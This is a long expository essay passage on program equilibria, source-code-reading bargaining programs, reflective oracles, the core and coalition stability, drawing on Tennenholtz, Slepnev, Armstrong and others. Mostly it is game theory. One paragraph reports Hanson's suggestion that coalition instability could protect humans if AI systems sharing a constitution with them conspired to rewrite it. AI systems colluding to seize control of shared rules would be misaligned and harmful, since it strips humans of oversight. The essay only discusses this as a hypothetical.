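With two players, the theorem covers every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its security value. An outcome is feasible if the players can produce it by each choosing an action or randomising separately. To reach any outcome the theorem covers, both players can submit the same program, which plays its player's part in the outcome if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise holds the other player down to its security value.

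The proof resembles the one for the copy-matching program. If both players submit this program, they get the chosen outcome. A player who submits anything else gets no more than its security value, which is no improvement. Conversely, no program equilibrium can give a player less than its security value, because the player could guarantee that much by submitting a program that ignores the opponent and plays the player's safest strategy.

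The two programs have identical texts, but each also reads a label identifying the player it represents. Copies used the same kind of label to follow a sign reading "A $80, B $20". The label allows a single text to support unequal shares.

In the game of secret claims over 100 coins, Ann and Bo each have a security value of zero, since either can ruin the other by claiming everything. Suppose they both submit this program:

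- If the other program is identical to this one, claim 70 coins for Ann or 30 for Bo.
- Otherwise, claim 100.

Ann gets 70 coins and Bo gets 30, which is worth about 5.5 to him. If Bo submits anything else, Ann's program claims all 100 and he gets nothing. The same is true for Ann. The programs would enforce a split of 50 and 50, 1 and 99, or any other division equally well.

When Ann and Bo wrote down their claims without programs, every split of all 100 coins was already an equilibrium. Programs add equilibria that waste coins. If each claims 10 coins without a program, either could gain by claiming more. But if each uses a program that claims 10 and switches to 100 when the other's program changes, neither can gain by changing, and 80 coins go to nobody. Readable programs can therefore enforce a bad agreement as firmly as a good one, and Ann and Bo can't use the theorem to choose between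 them.

*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) extends the theorem to programs that lose payoff by taking longer to compute. It also lets the players coordinate their random choices. Ann and Bo could then toss one coin to decide who gets the whole pile. With separate coins, they would sometimes both claim it and sometimes both leave it.

Tennenholtz's programs compare texts, so they share the brittleness of the copy-matcher. Cooper and colleagues asked how much of the theorem still holds if programs respond to simulated behaviour instead. Their programs read a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary earlier rounds to simulate. Each program then acts as it would in a repeated game with that history, and can punish a player who cheated in the simulation. These programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player strictly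 more than the others could hold it down to. The basic version almost certainly stops, but its simulations can multiply so fast that the average running time is infinite. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's can.

### A program that always demands nine

The program that enforces the split of 70 and 30 makes a costly threat. If Bo's program claims 30 but has a different text, Ann's program still claims 100, and she misses out on 70 coins. A program that maximised Ann's coins against its actual opponent would claim 70, but such a program has a different weakness.

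Suppose two programs divide $10. Each reads the other's text and names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount its program named, and otherwise both get nothing. Consider a program that works as follows:

- Against a copy of itself, it asks for 5, which is the most that two copies can both receive.
- Against a program that always demands a fixed amount, it asks for whatever is left.

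Two players who both submit the maximiser get 5 each. If one of them switches to a program that always demands 9, the other player's maximiser asks for 1, and the player who switched gets 9. The maximiser is therefore not a best reply to itself, so it is not an equilibrium for both players to submit it.

No program design avoids this conflict. If a program accepts $1 against a program that always demands $9, any opponent can get $9 from it by always demanding $9. Two copies of it could therefore be in equilibrium only if each got at least $9, which is impossible with $10 to divide. A program that demands $5 against its copy and $10 against every other program is a best reply to itself, but it gets nothing against the program that always demands $9, when it could have had $1.

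Being a best reply to oneself is clearly valuable in a tournament, where other people choose their programs after thinking about yours, but it is less clear that an agent should insist on it everywhere. Suppose the agent meets a program that demands 9. If someone chose that program because they expected the agent to give in, then the agent's willingness to give in produced the demand, and a policy of refusing would have removed the reason for it. If nobody chose it in anticipation of the agent's response, refusing loses a dollar and prevents nothing. Yielding may then be the right choice even though it fails the equilibrium test.

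LaVictoire and colleagues make a related point about FairBot using the example of a person with a cold. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital but doesn't, so it is technically cooperating with her in a prisoner's dilemma. She has no reason to repay it by infecting her friends. A fixed demand for $9 may likewise be just a feature of the world, with no one behind it who would respond to a refusal.

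The agent may not be able to tell which case it is in, because someone could write a program that always demands 9 whether or not they had predicted the agent's policy. Suppose a fraction *q* of its opponents choose their programs after predicting its policy, and would settle for 5 if they expected it to refuse anything worse. The rest demand 9 whatever it does. Always yielding earns the agent $1 from every opponent. Refusing earns it $5 from the first group and nothing from the second, an average of 5*q* dollars, so refusing is better if more than a fifth of its opponents respond to its policy.

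## Why a shared procedure leaves the division open

An agent that faces a demand for $9 has to guess whether someone chose the demand with the agent's policy in mind. Ann and Bo can avoid guessing if each knows that the other runs the same program, but they still need a program that tells each how many coins to claim. When Bo was an exact copy of Ann, maximising was enough to fix both claims at 50. When Bo has his square-root utility again, many programs would work, and he and Ann prefer different ones.

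### A test for shared procedures

We can treat a shared procedure *P* as a function that takes a game *G*, including every agent's utility function, and a position *i* in that game. It returns a demand for the agent in that position, such as a number of coins, which we write as *P*(*G*, *i*).

A procedure is self-consistent if no agent gains by departing from it while the others follow it. The claims then form a Nash equilibrium. In the game of secret claims, "claim 60" is not self-consistent, because both agents get nothing and either could get 40 by claiming 40. "Claim 40" also fails, because either agent could get 60 by claiming 60. "Claim 100" is self-consistent but wastes all the coins. We should therefore also require Pareto optimality, which here means that the two claims add up to exactly 100. Every procedure that meets this condition is self-consistent.

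A procedure should also ignore names, or it could give the larger share to the agent named Ann. Let *G*′ be the game *G* with the two agents' positions swapped. A procedure is impartial about names if *P*(*G*′, 2) = *P*(*G*, 1) and *P*(*G*′, 1) = *P*(*G*, 2). Kıbrıs calls the corresponding axiom for bargaining rules anonymity. Anonymity is stronger than the symmetry axiom, which applies only to games that the swap leaves unchanged.

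All four of the earlier answers to the 100-coin example come from procedures that pass these tests. Each procedure reads the two utility functions, applies its formula and returns a claim. If Ann and Bo exchanged utility functions, they would exchange claims. (The relative utilitarian procedure also needs a rule for ties, such as equal division.)

| Procedure | Ann's claim | Bo's claim | Units of Ann's utility that count as much as one of Bo's |
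|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 38.2 | 12.4 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 33.3 | 11.5 |
| Relative utilitarian | 75 | 25 | 10 |

Every split of the coins comes from some procedure that passes all the tests, so these four are not special. Ann would accept 50 coins for certain in place of an even chance of all 100, and Bo would accept 25. A procedure could compute these two amounts, give the agent with the higher amount a claim of *x* coins and the other a claim of 100 − *x*, and split the coins equally if the amounts tie. This procedure doesn't depend on names, and it is self-consistent whatever *x* is.

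### Which procedure should everyone run?

Hofstadter's players asked what they would want everyone to choose, given that everyone would make the same choice. Ann and Bo can ask the same about procedures. Of the four in the table, Ann wants everyone to run the relative utilitarian one, which gives her 75 coins, while Bo wants everyone to run equal money, which gives him 50. If the procedures with an adjustable *x* are also available, Ann wants *x* to be 100 and Bo wants it to be 0.

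The players reason in the same way but reach opposite conclusions because they have different utility functions. In a symmetric game, this method worked because the players agreed on which common choice was best. Here they agree only if they choose before learning which player each of them is.

Any rule that picks one division has to weigh Ann's utility against Bo's, at least implicitly. The last column of the table gives the weight implied by each split. For example, the split of 66.7 and 33.3 maximises Ann's utility plus 11.5 times Bo's. A procedure needn't use a weight explicitly, and the formula for equal money doesn't use utilities at all, but whatever split a procedure produces, some weight would produce the same one. Neither agent's preferences contain such a weight, because they only rank gambles over that agent's own coins.

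Ann and Bo might try to agree on a rule for choosing the procedure. Suppose they use one of the four rules to choose among the four procedures, without drawing lots. Ann gets at most 75 coins from any of these procedures, and Bo gets at most 50. The next table shows each agent's utility as a fraction of its utility at that maximum.

| Procedure | Ann's fraction | Bo's fraction | Smaller fraction | Product | Sum |
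|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 0.667 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.667 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.824 | 0.874 | **0.824** | 0.720 | 1.698 |
| Nash | 0.889 | 0.816 | 0.816 | **0.726** | 1.705 |
| Relative utilitarian | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | **1.707** |

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule makes the smaller fraction as large as possible, so it chooses the Kalai–Smorodinsky procedure. Nash's rule maximises the product of the fractions and chooses the Nash procedure. The relative utilitarian rule maximises their sum and chooses itself. Equal money also chooses itself, because it is the only option that gives Ann and Bo equal numbers of coins. Since each rule chooses itself, using the rules to choose a procedure brings Ann and Bo no closer to an answer. If they could draw lots, Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would mix its own procedure with Nash's, but the other three would still choose themselves.

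When every procedure is available, choosing a procedure is the same problem as choosing a split. Each procedure amounts to a split, every split is available, and both agents get nothing if they choose different procedures and their claims conflict.

### A game of choosing rules

One line of research lets the agents compete over the rule itself. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (Van Damme, 1986), two agents each name a bargaining rule. Each rule must satisfy Pareto optimality, scale invariance, symmetry and a condition about attitudes to risk. If the two rules give incompatible answers, a mechanism removes every outcome that would give an agent more than its own rule awarded it. It then applies both rules to the smaller problem and repeats the process until the answers agree.

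Suppose Ann names Nash's rule and Bo names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. She claims 66.7 coins and he claims 38.2, which together exceed the coins available. The mechanism then caps each agent at the amount they claimed. Nash's rule still gives Ann 66.7, because of its independence axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on the most each agent could get. The caps lower Ann's maximum utility by 33% and Bo's by 38%, so this rule shifts in Ann's favour and now gives Bo 35.6 coins. The next round gives him 34.4, and his share keeps falling towards 33.3.

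If both agents name Nash's rule, Bo gains nothing by switching to Kalai and Smorodinsky's, but if both name Kalai and Smorodinsky's, Ann gains by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proves that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash's. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) reaches the same result with a different game, which allows any rule and any number of players.

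These results don't remove the arbiter, because somebody has to choose the mechanism. Van Damme's works by deleting options, which gives an obvious advantage to Nash's rule, the one whose answer doesn't change when unchosen options are removed. Bo would do better with equal money, so he has no reason to enter the game unless something obliges him to. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) shows that van Damme's mechanism can also produce outcomes that are not Pareto optimal, and proposes a modified version. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* also finds undesirable properties in a rival mechanism by Chun, which likewise leaves only one rule.

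### Slepnev's argument

Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote online as cousin_it, gave a general reason to doubt that a better maximiser would solve the problem:

1. Suppose a program maximises its own utility and plays every game well, including games against itself.
2. Take any game, put a copy of the program in each position, and run them. The copies reach some outcome.
3. This gives a standard way to calculate a "fair" outcome for every game, in the sense of fairness that reflects bargaining power.
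4. Theorists have found many competing solutions for games without transferable utility, and no clear winner. A single standard solution is therefore very unlikely to exist.
5. So a program that plays every game well is very unlikely to exist either.

He made exceptions for symmetric games, where the copies can choose the best outcome that treats them alike, and for games with transferable utility, where he was willing to use the Shapley value.

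The fourth step relies on the state of the literature, so the argument is not a proof. It also assumes that only one program could play well. Any program that always gives an answer defines an outcome for every game, and the four procedures for the coins each do so without wasting anything. It seems more accurate to conclude that many programs play well against themselves, and that "maximise your own utility" is too vague to identify one of them.

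Slepnev also saw a technical obstacle. FairBot searches only for a proof that its opponent cooperates. A general maximiser would search for proofs of statements such as "if I cooperate, I get 3" and "if I defect, I get 1", and take the action with the highest number. Suppose the maximiser finds these two proofs. To prove that the maximiser will cooperate, its opponent must also rule out a proof of "if I defect, I get 42". Such a proof would exist only if the proof system were inconsistent, but a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

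Another participant in the discussion suggested a way around this for games with two actions. The program takes a default action unless it can prove that the other action has a higher payoff. With defection as the default, the program cooperates with near-copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and defects against opponents that always cooperate. But someone has to choose the default and, in games with more than two actions, which alternative the program tries to justify first. The participant later noticed that two such programs may be unable to reach an outcome where one takes its default action and the other does not, even if both would prefer that outcome.

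Slepnev thought that proposals like this one repeated an old mistake by replacing one method of enforcement (comparing source code) with another (searching for proofs) in the hope that fairness would emerge. He insisted that fairness and enforcement are separate problems. The folk theorem for programs supports him, since the same method can enforce a 50/50 split or a 99/1 split.

One of several replies, which Slepnev himself found plausible, is that the abstract game leaves out facts that decide real cases. In a well-known model where two people take turns making offers, for example, the division depends on how impatient each of them is. A description that lists only the possible splits omits this impatience, so it leaves the division undetermined. Such facts could well explain how people settle on a division. But they help a shared procedure only if the agents' situation contains them, and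 even then the division may reward patience or speed more than anything we would call fair.

Another participant expected bargaining to become solvable once we know how an agent should decide when it can't prove exactly what it will get. Slepnev answered that theorists had already tried making games slightly uncertain, and that this wasn't enough.

A third suggestion was to treat a pair of cooperating agents as a new agent whose utility is the sum of the logarithms of its members' gains. In the 100-coin example, this new agent would give Ann 66.7 coins, because maximising that sum is the same as maximising Nash's product. If its utility were instead the sum of its members' rescaled utilities, it would give her 75. Ann and Bo would therefore still have to choose the new agent's utility function.

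### What rankings alone can settle

If weighing utilities is the problem, perhaps a procedure should use only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. Agents can rank outcomes without comparing themselves to anyone else, and Fourny's elimination method uses only such rankings. A rule is ordinal if its choice depends only on these rankings, so replacing an agent's utilities with any other numbers in the same order doesn't change the agreement it chooses.

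Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that this doesn't work for two agents. Safra and Samet explain in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players* (2004) that no ordinal rule for two-player bargaining is both Pareto optimal and non-discriminating. One example proves it. Let Ann's utility be *x* and Bo's be *y*, both at least zero. They can reach any pair with *x* + *y* ≤ 1, and they get (0, 0) if they disagree.

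1. Replace Ann's utility *x* with *x*², and Bo's utility *y* with 1 − (1 − *y*)². Both new numbers rise whenever the old ones do, so neither agent's ranking changes.
2. On the frontier, *y* = 1 − *x*. Bo's new utility there is 1 − *x*², and Ann's is *x*². These add up to 1, so the new frontier is the same line as the old one. The disagreement point is still (0, 0).
3. The rule therefore faces the same problem as before, and has to choose the same pair of numbers.
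4. But an ordinal rule also has to choose the same agreement as before. If it first chose (*x*, 1 − *x*), it must now choose (*x*², 1 − *x*²).
5. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *x*², so *x* is 0 or 1. One agent gets everything.

To see the contradiction in coins, suppose that both agents start with utilities equal to their fraction of 100 coins, and that the rule chooses (0.5, 0.5), so each gets 50 coins. With the new utilities, (0.5, 0.5) corresponds to 70.7 coins for Ann and 29.3 for Bo. Each agent still wants more coins, so their rankings are the same, but the rule produces a different agreement.

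If we drop Pareto optimality, the disagreement point is the only other feasible point that survives the rescaling. The rule could always choose that point, but then the agents would never cooperate.

The proof doesn't cover equal division of the money, because that rule uses the coins themselves and not only utilities. It doesn't cover Fourny's method either, because that method applies to games with finitely many outcomes. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinal rules exist in the finite case. For example, suppose Ann may receive only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 coins, with the rest going to Bo. Both rank the equal split third, so a rule could choose the middle of the list. If we add options that give Ann 60, 70, 80 or 90 coins, the middle option gives her 70, so whoever writes the list can decide the division.

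The impossibility also disappears with three or more agents who all have to agree. Shapley found a rule for three that is ordinal, Pareto optimal and symmetric. Suppose their utilities can add up to at most 1, and each gets 0 without an agreement. The rule starts with amounts such that any two of them would leave exactly 0 for the third agent. Any two must then add up to 1, so each amount is 1/2. The three amounts together exceed 1, so the next round uses 1/2 in place of 0. Any two must now leave 1/2 for the third, so each is 1/4. Further rounds give 3/8 and 5/16, and the sequence approaches 1/3 each.

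With two agents, the same steps alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Safra and Samet extend the construction to more than three agents and describe another extension that is also Pareto optimal and symmetric.

Ann and Bo's rankings contain too little information for any acceptable rule of this kind. Their preferences over gambles contain enough for several, but Ann and Bo disagree about which to use.

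### Oracles that select an equilibrium

So far the procedure has only returned a claim. A more ambitious program would predict the other agent and respond as well as it can. The game of matching pennies shows a familiar difficulty with this. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, whichever is about to lose will switch, so no pair of choices is consistent.

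*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) solves this with an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. An ordinary predictor would always be wrong about a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so both answers are acceptable.

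An agent with two possible actions can use the oracle to decide which one has the higher expected utility, counting only what the action causes. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who do this always play a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

Suppose two agents who value coins linearly can each claim either 80 or 20. As before, they get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100. The game has three equilibria, so there are three ways for an oracle to answer:

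| First agent | Second agent | Average coins |
|---|---|---|
| Claims 80 | Claims 20 | 80 and 20 |
| Claims 20 | Claims 80 | 20 and 80 |
| Claims 80 three quarters of the time | Claims 80 three quarters of the time | 20 and 20 |

In the first row, the oracle returns 80 as the better choice for the first agent and 20 for the second. Each answer is correct given what the other agent does, and the same is true in the second row. The agents' code and preferences are the same in every row and only the oracle differs, so the oracle is an arbiter.

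*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that start out uncertain about each other and learn as they play. It constructs a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. In a known game that repeats forever, such learners come close to a Nash equilibrium. A computer can approximate some of the oracles they need as closely as we like, but it can't determine how close an approximation is.

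Wyeth and colleagues say the oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point", meaning a set of beliefs that remains correct when everyone acts on it. They find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they suggest the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Ann and Bo's designer could give them a shared oracle, but in doing so would also choose their equilibrium.

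### Agents that look for improvements

A Nash equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked on similar questions, designed agents that use a reflective oracle to do better. His "locally Pareto" agent works as follows:

1. It asks the oracle how likely each of its own actions is, and how likely each of the other agent's actions is.
2. It checks whether small shifts in these probabilities would make both agents better off.
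3. If so, it usually acts on the reported probabilities but occasionally takes the action that the improvement calls for. Otherwise it just acts on the reported probabilities.

The oracle's report has to be true. If it left room for a small improvement, the agent would shift its behaviour and make the report false, so it must leave none. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents therefore reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, up to a small error.

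However, the outcome could be any Pareto-optimal one, including one in which an agent always cooperates and gets nothing. Against an opponent that always defects, the agent has to cooperate, because being exploited is Pareto-optimal and mutual defection is not. Armstrong's second version avoids this by playing safe whenever the reported outcome is worth less to the agent than its security value. With the payoffs used earlier, two agents of this kind get at least 1 each, but their payoffs can still fall anywhere from (1, 3.67) through (3, 3) to (3.67, 1). The oracle determines where, even though the game is symmetric and the agents are identical.

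An agent could try to narrow this range by insisting on more. If it plays safe whenever it would get less than 2, mutual defection becomes a possible outcome again. Each agent sees a report of mutual defection, finds it worth less than 2 and defects, which makes the report true. Armstrong avoids this by giving each agent a region of acceptable outcomes. Two agents whose regions overlap enough can cooperate, and they reach some point on the efficient edge of the overlap. If they are too greedy, no efficient outcome is acceptable to both, so they both defect. He concludes that an agent generally does better against some opponents only by doing worse against others.

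Armstrong's agents look for small improvements, so they can miss a large one. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If both are hunting hares, slightly increasing the chance of hunting a stag makes things worse, so the agents can stay at 3 each. Armstrong also designed agents that look for larger improvements and share a source of random numbers. They always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but when several are available, they move towards one at random.

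A later refinement, the cooperative oracle, builds the search for improvements into the oracle. Suppose each of two players cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Any common probability is then consistent, and an ordinary reflective oracle could report any of them. The cooperative oracle reports a probability of 1, because certain cooperation is best for both. For Ann and Bo, this rules out splits that waste coins but leaves all the others possible. The goal was for each player to specify what it considers a fair outcome for itself, but how a player should work that out remained an open question.

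## Coalitions of three or more agents

Ann and Bo need each other to get any coins, but with three or more agents, some of them may be able to take the whole gain and leave the others out. A division then has to ensure that no agent or group would do better by leaving.

The economist Robin Hanson gave Yudkowsky a puzzle about this, which Yudkowsky listed in 2009 among the problems he couldn't solve. Ten selfish agents, A to J, divide a pie by majority vote, so any six of them can decide who gets what. Suppose A to F agree to take a sixth each. A and B can then offer G, H, I and J, who have nothing, an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves. These six all gain, so they vote for the change. But now G and H can join C, D, E and F, who have just lost everything, and these six can take a sixth each.

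| | A and B | C, D, E and F | G and H | I and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First majority | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 | 0 |
| Second majority | 1/4 each | 0 | 1/8 each | 1/8 each |
| Third majority | 0 | 1/6 each | 1/6 each | 0 |

Six agents again have a sixth each, so the process can start over. No other division would end it, because the six agents with the smallest shares always have at most six tenths of the pie between them. They can vote themselves the whole pie and share the extra four tenths or more, so that each gains.

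Hanson suggested that this instability might protect humans who share a constitution with AI systems, because if the AIs conspired to rewrite it, some other group could always upset their agreement. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this protection.

### The core

The core is the set of divisions under which no group could do better by leaving. When utility is transferable, a division is in the core if it distributes everything the agents can get together and gives every group at least what it could get by itself. Hanson's game has an empty core because, under any division, some group of six gets less than the whole pie, which it could take by itself.

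Serrano describes a general test for whether the core is non-empty. The agents split their time among several groups, with all the members of a group spending the same fraction of their time in it. Each group earns that fraction of its worth. Bondareva and Shapley proved in the 1960s that the core is non-empty exactly when no such split lets the agents earn more in total than they can by all working together.

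The three musicians from the earlier example barely pass. They can earn $900 as a trio, and $800, $600 or $400 as duos. If each duo performed half the time, they would earn 400 + 300 + 200 = $900, the same as the trio. The core contains just one division:

1. The first and second musicians could earn $800 as a duo, so the third can't get more than $100.
2. By the same reasoning, the second can't get more than $300 and the first can't get more than $500.
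3. These limits add up to exactly $900, so each musician gets the full amount of her limit.

Under the Shapley value, the three musicians get $400, $300 and $200. This division is not in the core, because the first two get $700 between them and could earn $800 without the third. Serrano treats the core, but not the Shapley value, as a prediction of what happens when groups can form freely. The Shapley division he recommends would not last here if the musicians were free to leave.

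### Freaky Fairness

Slepnev tried to combine the Shapley value with readable source code. His program, Freaky Fairness, plays any game with transferable utility and any number of players. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the security value of every group, which is the most its members can guarantee themselves in total if they act together and may randomise.
2. Compare the text of every other program with this one. Exact copies are friends, and all other programs are enemies.
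3. If there are no enemies, calculate the Shapley value from the groups' security values. Play this player's part in the outcome with the largest total, then make whatever payments are needed to give every player its Shapley value.
4. If there are enemies, play this player's part in holding their total down to their security value.

The program extends the copy-matching program to many players by comparing texts and punishing outsiders. The division in step 3 comes from axioms, but a player has a reason to submit the program even if it doesn't accept them. If everyone else submits the program, a player who submits anything else gets at most its own security value. By submitting the program, it gets its Shapley value, which is at least as large because a player always adds at least its own security value to any group it joins.

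Freaky Fairness therefore lets the players themselves enforce a top-down rule, without wasting any value. But like the programs that split 100 coins, it would work equally well with any other rule that gives each player at least its security value, so Slepnev acted as the arbiter when he chose the Shapley value.

### What a group is worth

The Shapley value depends on what each group is worth, and Slepnev was worried that there are two ways to calculate this. One is the amount a group can guarantee itself if it has to act first. The other is the amount it can get, whatever the others do, if it acts after seeing their choice. The following payoffs, in dollars, reproduce the problem he found:

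| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 1 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3.02, 2.02 |

If the players can sign a contract, they will choose Top and Right, for a total of $6. The Shapley value gives each player what that player is worth alone plus half of what remains. If a player's worth alone is what they can guarantee when acting first, it is $2 for the row player and $2.02 for the column player. They then get $2.99 and $3.01, so the row player owes the column player a penny. If it is what they can guarantee when acting second, it is $3.02 for the row player and $3 for the column player. They then get $3.01 and $2.99, so the column player owes the row player a penny.

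Randomising makes the two methods agree, by the minimax theorem, and Freaky Fairness uses the randomised version. Slepnev was still uneasy because the division depends on the bottom-right outcome, which the players never use. They could get the same average payoffs by mixing the other three outcomes. Yet raising the row player's payoff in the bottom-right outcome from $3.02 to $3.10 increases that player's share of the $6 by about a cent and a half.

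The amounts in this game are tiny, but assumptions about outsiders can also determine whether any stable division exists. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents in distant parts of the universe who have different goals, can't communicate, and cooperate only because they reason alike. Treutlein assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents.

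The core is never empty if outsiders respond to a breakaway group with the strategy that is worst for it among those that are Pareto optimal for themselves, but it can be empty if they respond by playing a Nash equilibrium, because two agents who cooperate may harm a third. Even Nash's bargaining rule, which Treutlein thinks such agents might converge on, sometimes gives a division that a subgroup would do better to leave. Hanson's pie doesn't fit the assumption about separate contributions, because a vote is worth nothing without five others.

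### Three nominations and $300

Slepnev originally thought that Freaky Fairness was stable against groups as well as individuals, which would make it a strong Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no group can benefit all its members by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. A reader called benelliott refuted the claim in a post titled *Freaky unfairness*.

His counterexample has three players, each of whom nominates one player and may nominate themselves. Anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If each player gets one nomination, nobody wins anything, and this is what happens when they all nominate themselves. With Freaky Fairness, the game goes as follows:

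1. A single player can guarantee nothing. Any two players can guarantee $300, and so can all three.
2. The players are in identical positions, so the Shapley value is $100 each. If they all submit Freaky Fairness, they nominate one player, who shares the prize equally.
3. If one player submits something else, the two copies nominate one of themselves and take $150 each. The outsider gets nothing.
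4. If two players submit something else, they can nominate one of themselves and take $150 each. The remaining copy tries to hold them to their security value, but their security value is the whole $300.

Slepnev's proof relied on the assumption that the Shapley value pays every group at least its security value. It pays every individual at least that much, but here it pays each pair only $200. A different rule would not help, because each pair would need at least $300. The three pairs together include every player twice, so the prize would have to be at least $450.

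In the comments, benelliott added that when the core is empty, no set of programs can be stable against groups. Whatever programs the players submit, some group gets less in total than its security value, so its members could switch to programs that secure that amount and split the increase so that each gains. Slepnev accepted the correction.

Freaky Fairness is still always an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as a commenter noted, though benelliott replied that it is one of infinitely many. It is stable against groups exactly when the Shapley value lies in the core. If the musicians' earnings were security values, two of them would abandon it. His post points out that we can repair the program in such cases by making it pay a division in the core, which for the musicians would be $500, $300 and $100. But the core often contains many divisions, so the programmer would still have to choose one.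 When Ann and an exact copy of her divide 100 coins, for example, the core contains every split that uses all the coins.

### Whether copies would break away

The test for a strong Nash equilibrium assumes that when a group leaves, the outsiders don't change their strategies. Agents with a shared procedure can't assume this when deciding whether to leave, because the outsiders are making the same decision by the same reasoning. For example, suppose three copies with no labels sit in a circle and play the nomination game. If each tries to form a pair by nominating the player on its left, each gets one nomination and nobody wins.

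In general, unlabelled copies that follow a common policy have equal expected winnings, so none of them can expect more than $100. They could use a shared coin to pick two players who would take $150 each, but that is also worth only $100 on average, and copies that dislike risk would prefer $100 for certain. (They do need a shared signal to agree on whom to nominate, but none of them minds who it is if the winner shares the prize.)

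One of Yudkowsky's readers made a similar argument about the pie. An agent that keeps joining majorities and then losing its place in them can expect a tenth of the pie on average. If all the agents foresee this, they can agree on a tenth each immediately and skip the bargaining. Any agent that upsets the agreement risks ending up in the minority.

This seems right as long as nothing distinguishes the agents. But once six of them have drafted an agreement, each knows that it is one of the six and would get a sixth instead of a tenth. Reasoning in the same way as the six no longer protects the other four. The six can still worry about each other, because an agent that leaves one majority for a better offer should expect its new partners to leave for a better offer too.

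The lecture notes *The bargaining set* describe a weaker kind of stability that takes such counter-offers into account. Suppose the players in the nomination game have agreed on $100 each. Player 1 objects that player 3 gets too much and proposes a pair with player 2, without player 3. Player 1 wants more than $100, so must offer player 2 less than $200. Player 3 can match that offer and still keep at least $100. Every objection can be answered this way, so equal division is stable in this sense. It is also stable in Hanson's game, because the agent who would be left out can take the objector's place on the same terms.

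A division that is stable in this way exists whenever the players can divide what they earn so that each gets at least what it could get alone. But the division may be unfair. In another example from the notes, five players have one vote each, a sixth has none, and three votes win the prize. One stable division gives two sevenths of the prize to the player with no vote and one seventh to each of the others.

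In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, Moldovanu (1992) considers only departures that are themselves stable, meaning that no smaller group within the departing group would gain by changing its plans again. In his model, a player proposes a group and a division of the payoff among its members, and a player who rejects the proposal can make the next one. The game ends as soon as one group agrees. If the core is empty, only a pair can form. In the nomination game, its members get $150 each and the third player gets nothing. Neither member has a reason to refuse this division, because no other partner would offer more than $150.

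In Moldovanu's model, the excluded player has no time to match an offer once a pair has agreed. Players who each submit a program once, with no chance to revise it, are in much the same position. I therefore think the possibility of a counter-offer would do little to keep them dividing equally, unless they had to choose their programs without being able to tell one another apart.

The agents could instead agree to penalties for leaving. In *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players in a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players sign contracts before they play, agreeing to lose certain amounts if they don't cooperate fully. With suitable amounts, joint cooperation becomes a strong Nash equilibrium. In the nomination game, a $60 penalty would reduce each deviator's $150 to $90, which is less than the $100 each player gets from equal division, so no pair would gain by leaving. But the same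 penalty would also protect a division of $120, $90 and $90. And two players who expected to form a pair would have no reason to sign.

Repeated play can have a similar effect. *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games* (2012) describes a majority game played over many rounds that has a stable division, even though the core of each round is empty. Groups accept less than they could take immediately because leaving doesn't guarantee them a larger share.

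### Unequal agents

The case for equal division depends on the agents being interchangeable. Serrano's parliaments are a good test of cases where they aren't. In one, a majority requires 51 of the 100 seats. One party has 35 seats and five parties have 13 each, so the large party needs two small ones to win, while any four small parties can win without it. The core is empty. For example, if the large party takes everything, the small parties can unite and take a fifth each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself.

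The large party's Shapley value is a third of the total. It turns a losing group into a winning one only if it joins third or fourth, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Each small party gets 2/15, or about 13%. These shares are close to the parties' shares of the seats, but that is partly luck. In another of Serrano's parliaments, two parties have 48 seats each and four have one seat each:

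| Rule | Each large party | Each small party |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Proportional to seats | 48% | 1% |
| Shapley value | 30% | 10% |

The small parties' Shapley values are ten times their seat shares because the two large parties compete for their votes. The core is empty here too, so for each of these divisions, some majority could gain by abandoning it.

If all six parties run the same procedure, they can calculate every row of the table, but the large parties will prefer the second row and the small parties the first. Symmetry can justify equal shares for the two large parties and equal shares for the four small ones, but this still allows each large party to get anything from nothing to half of the total.

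## Fairness derived from bargaining and self-interest

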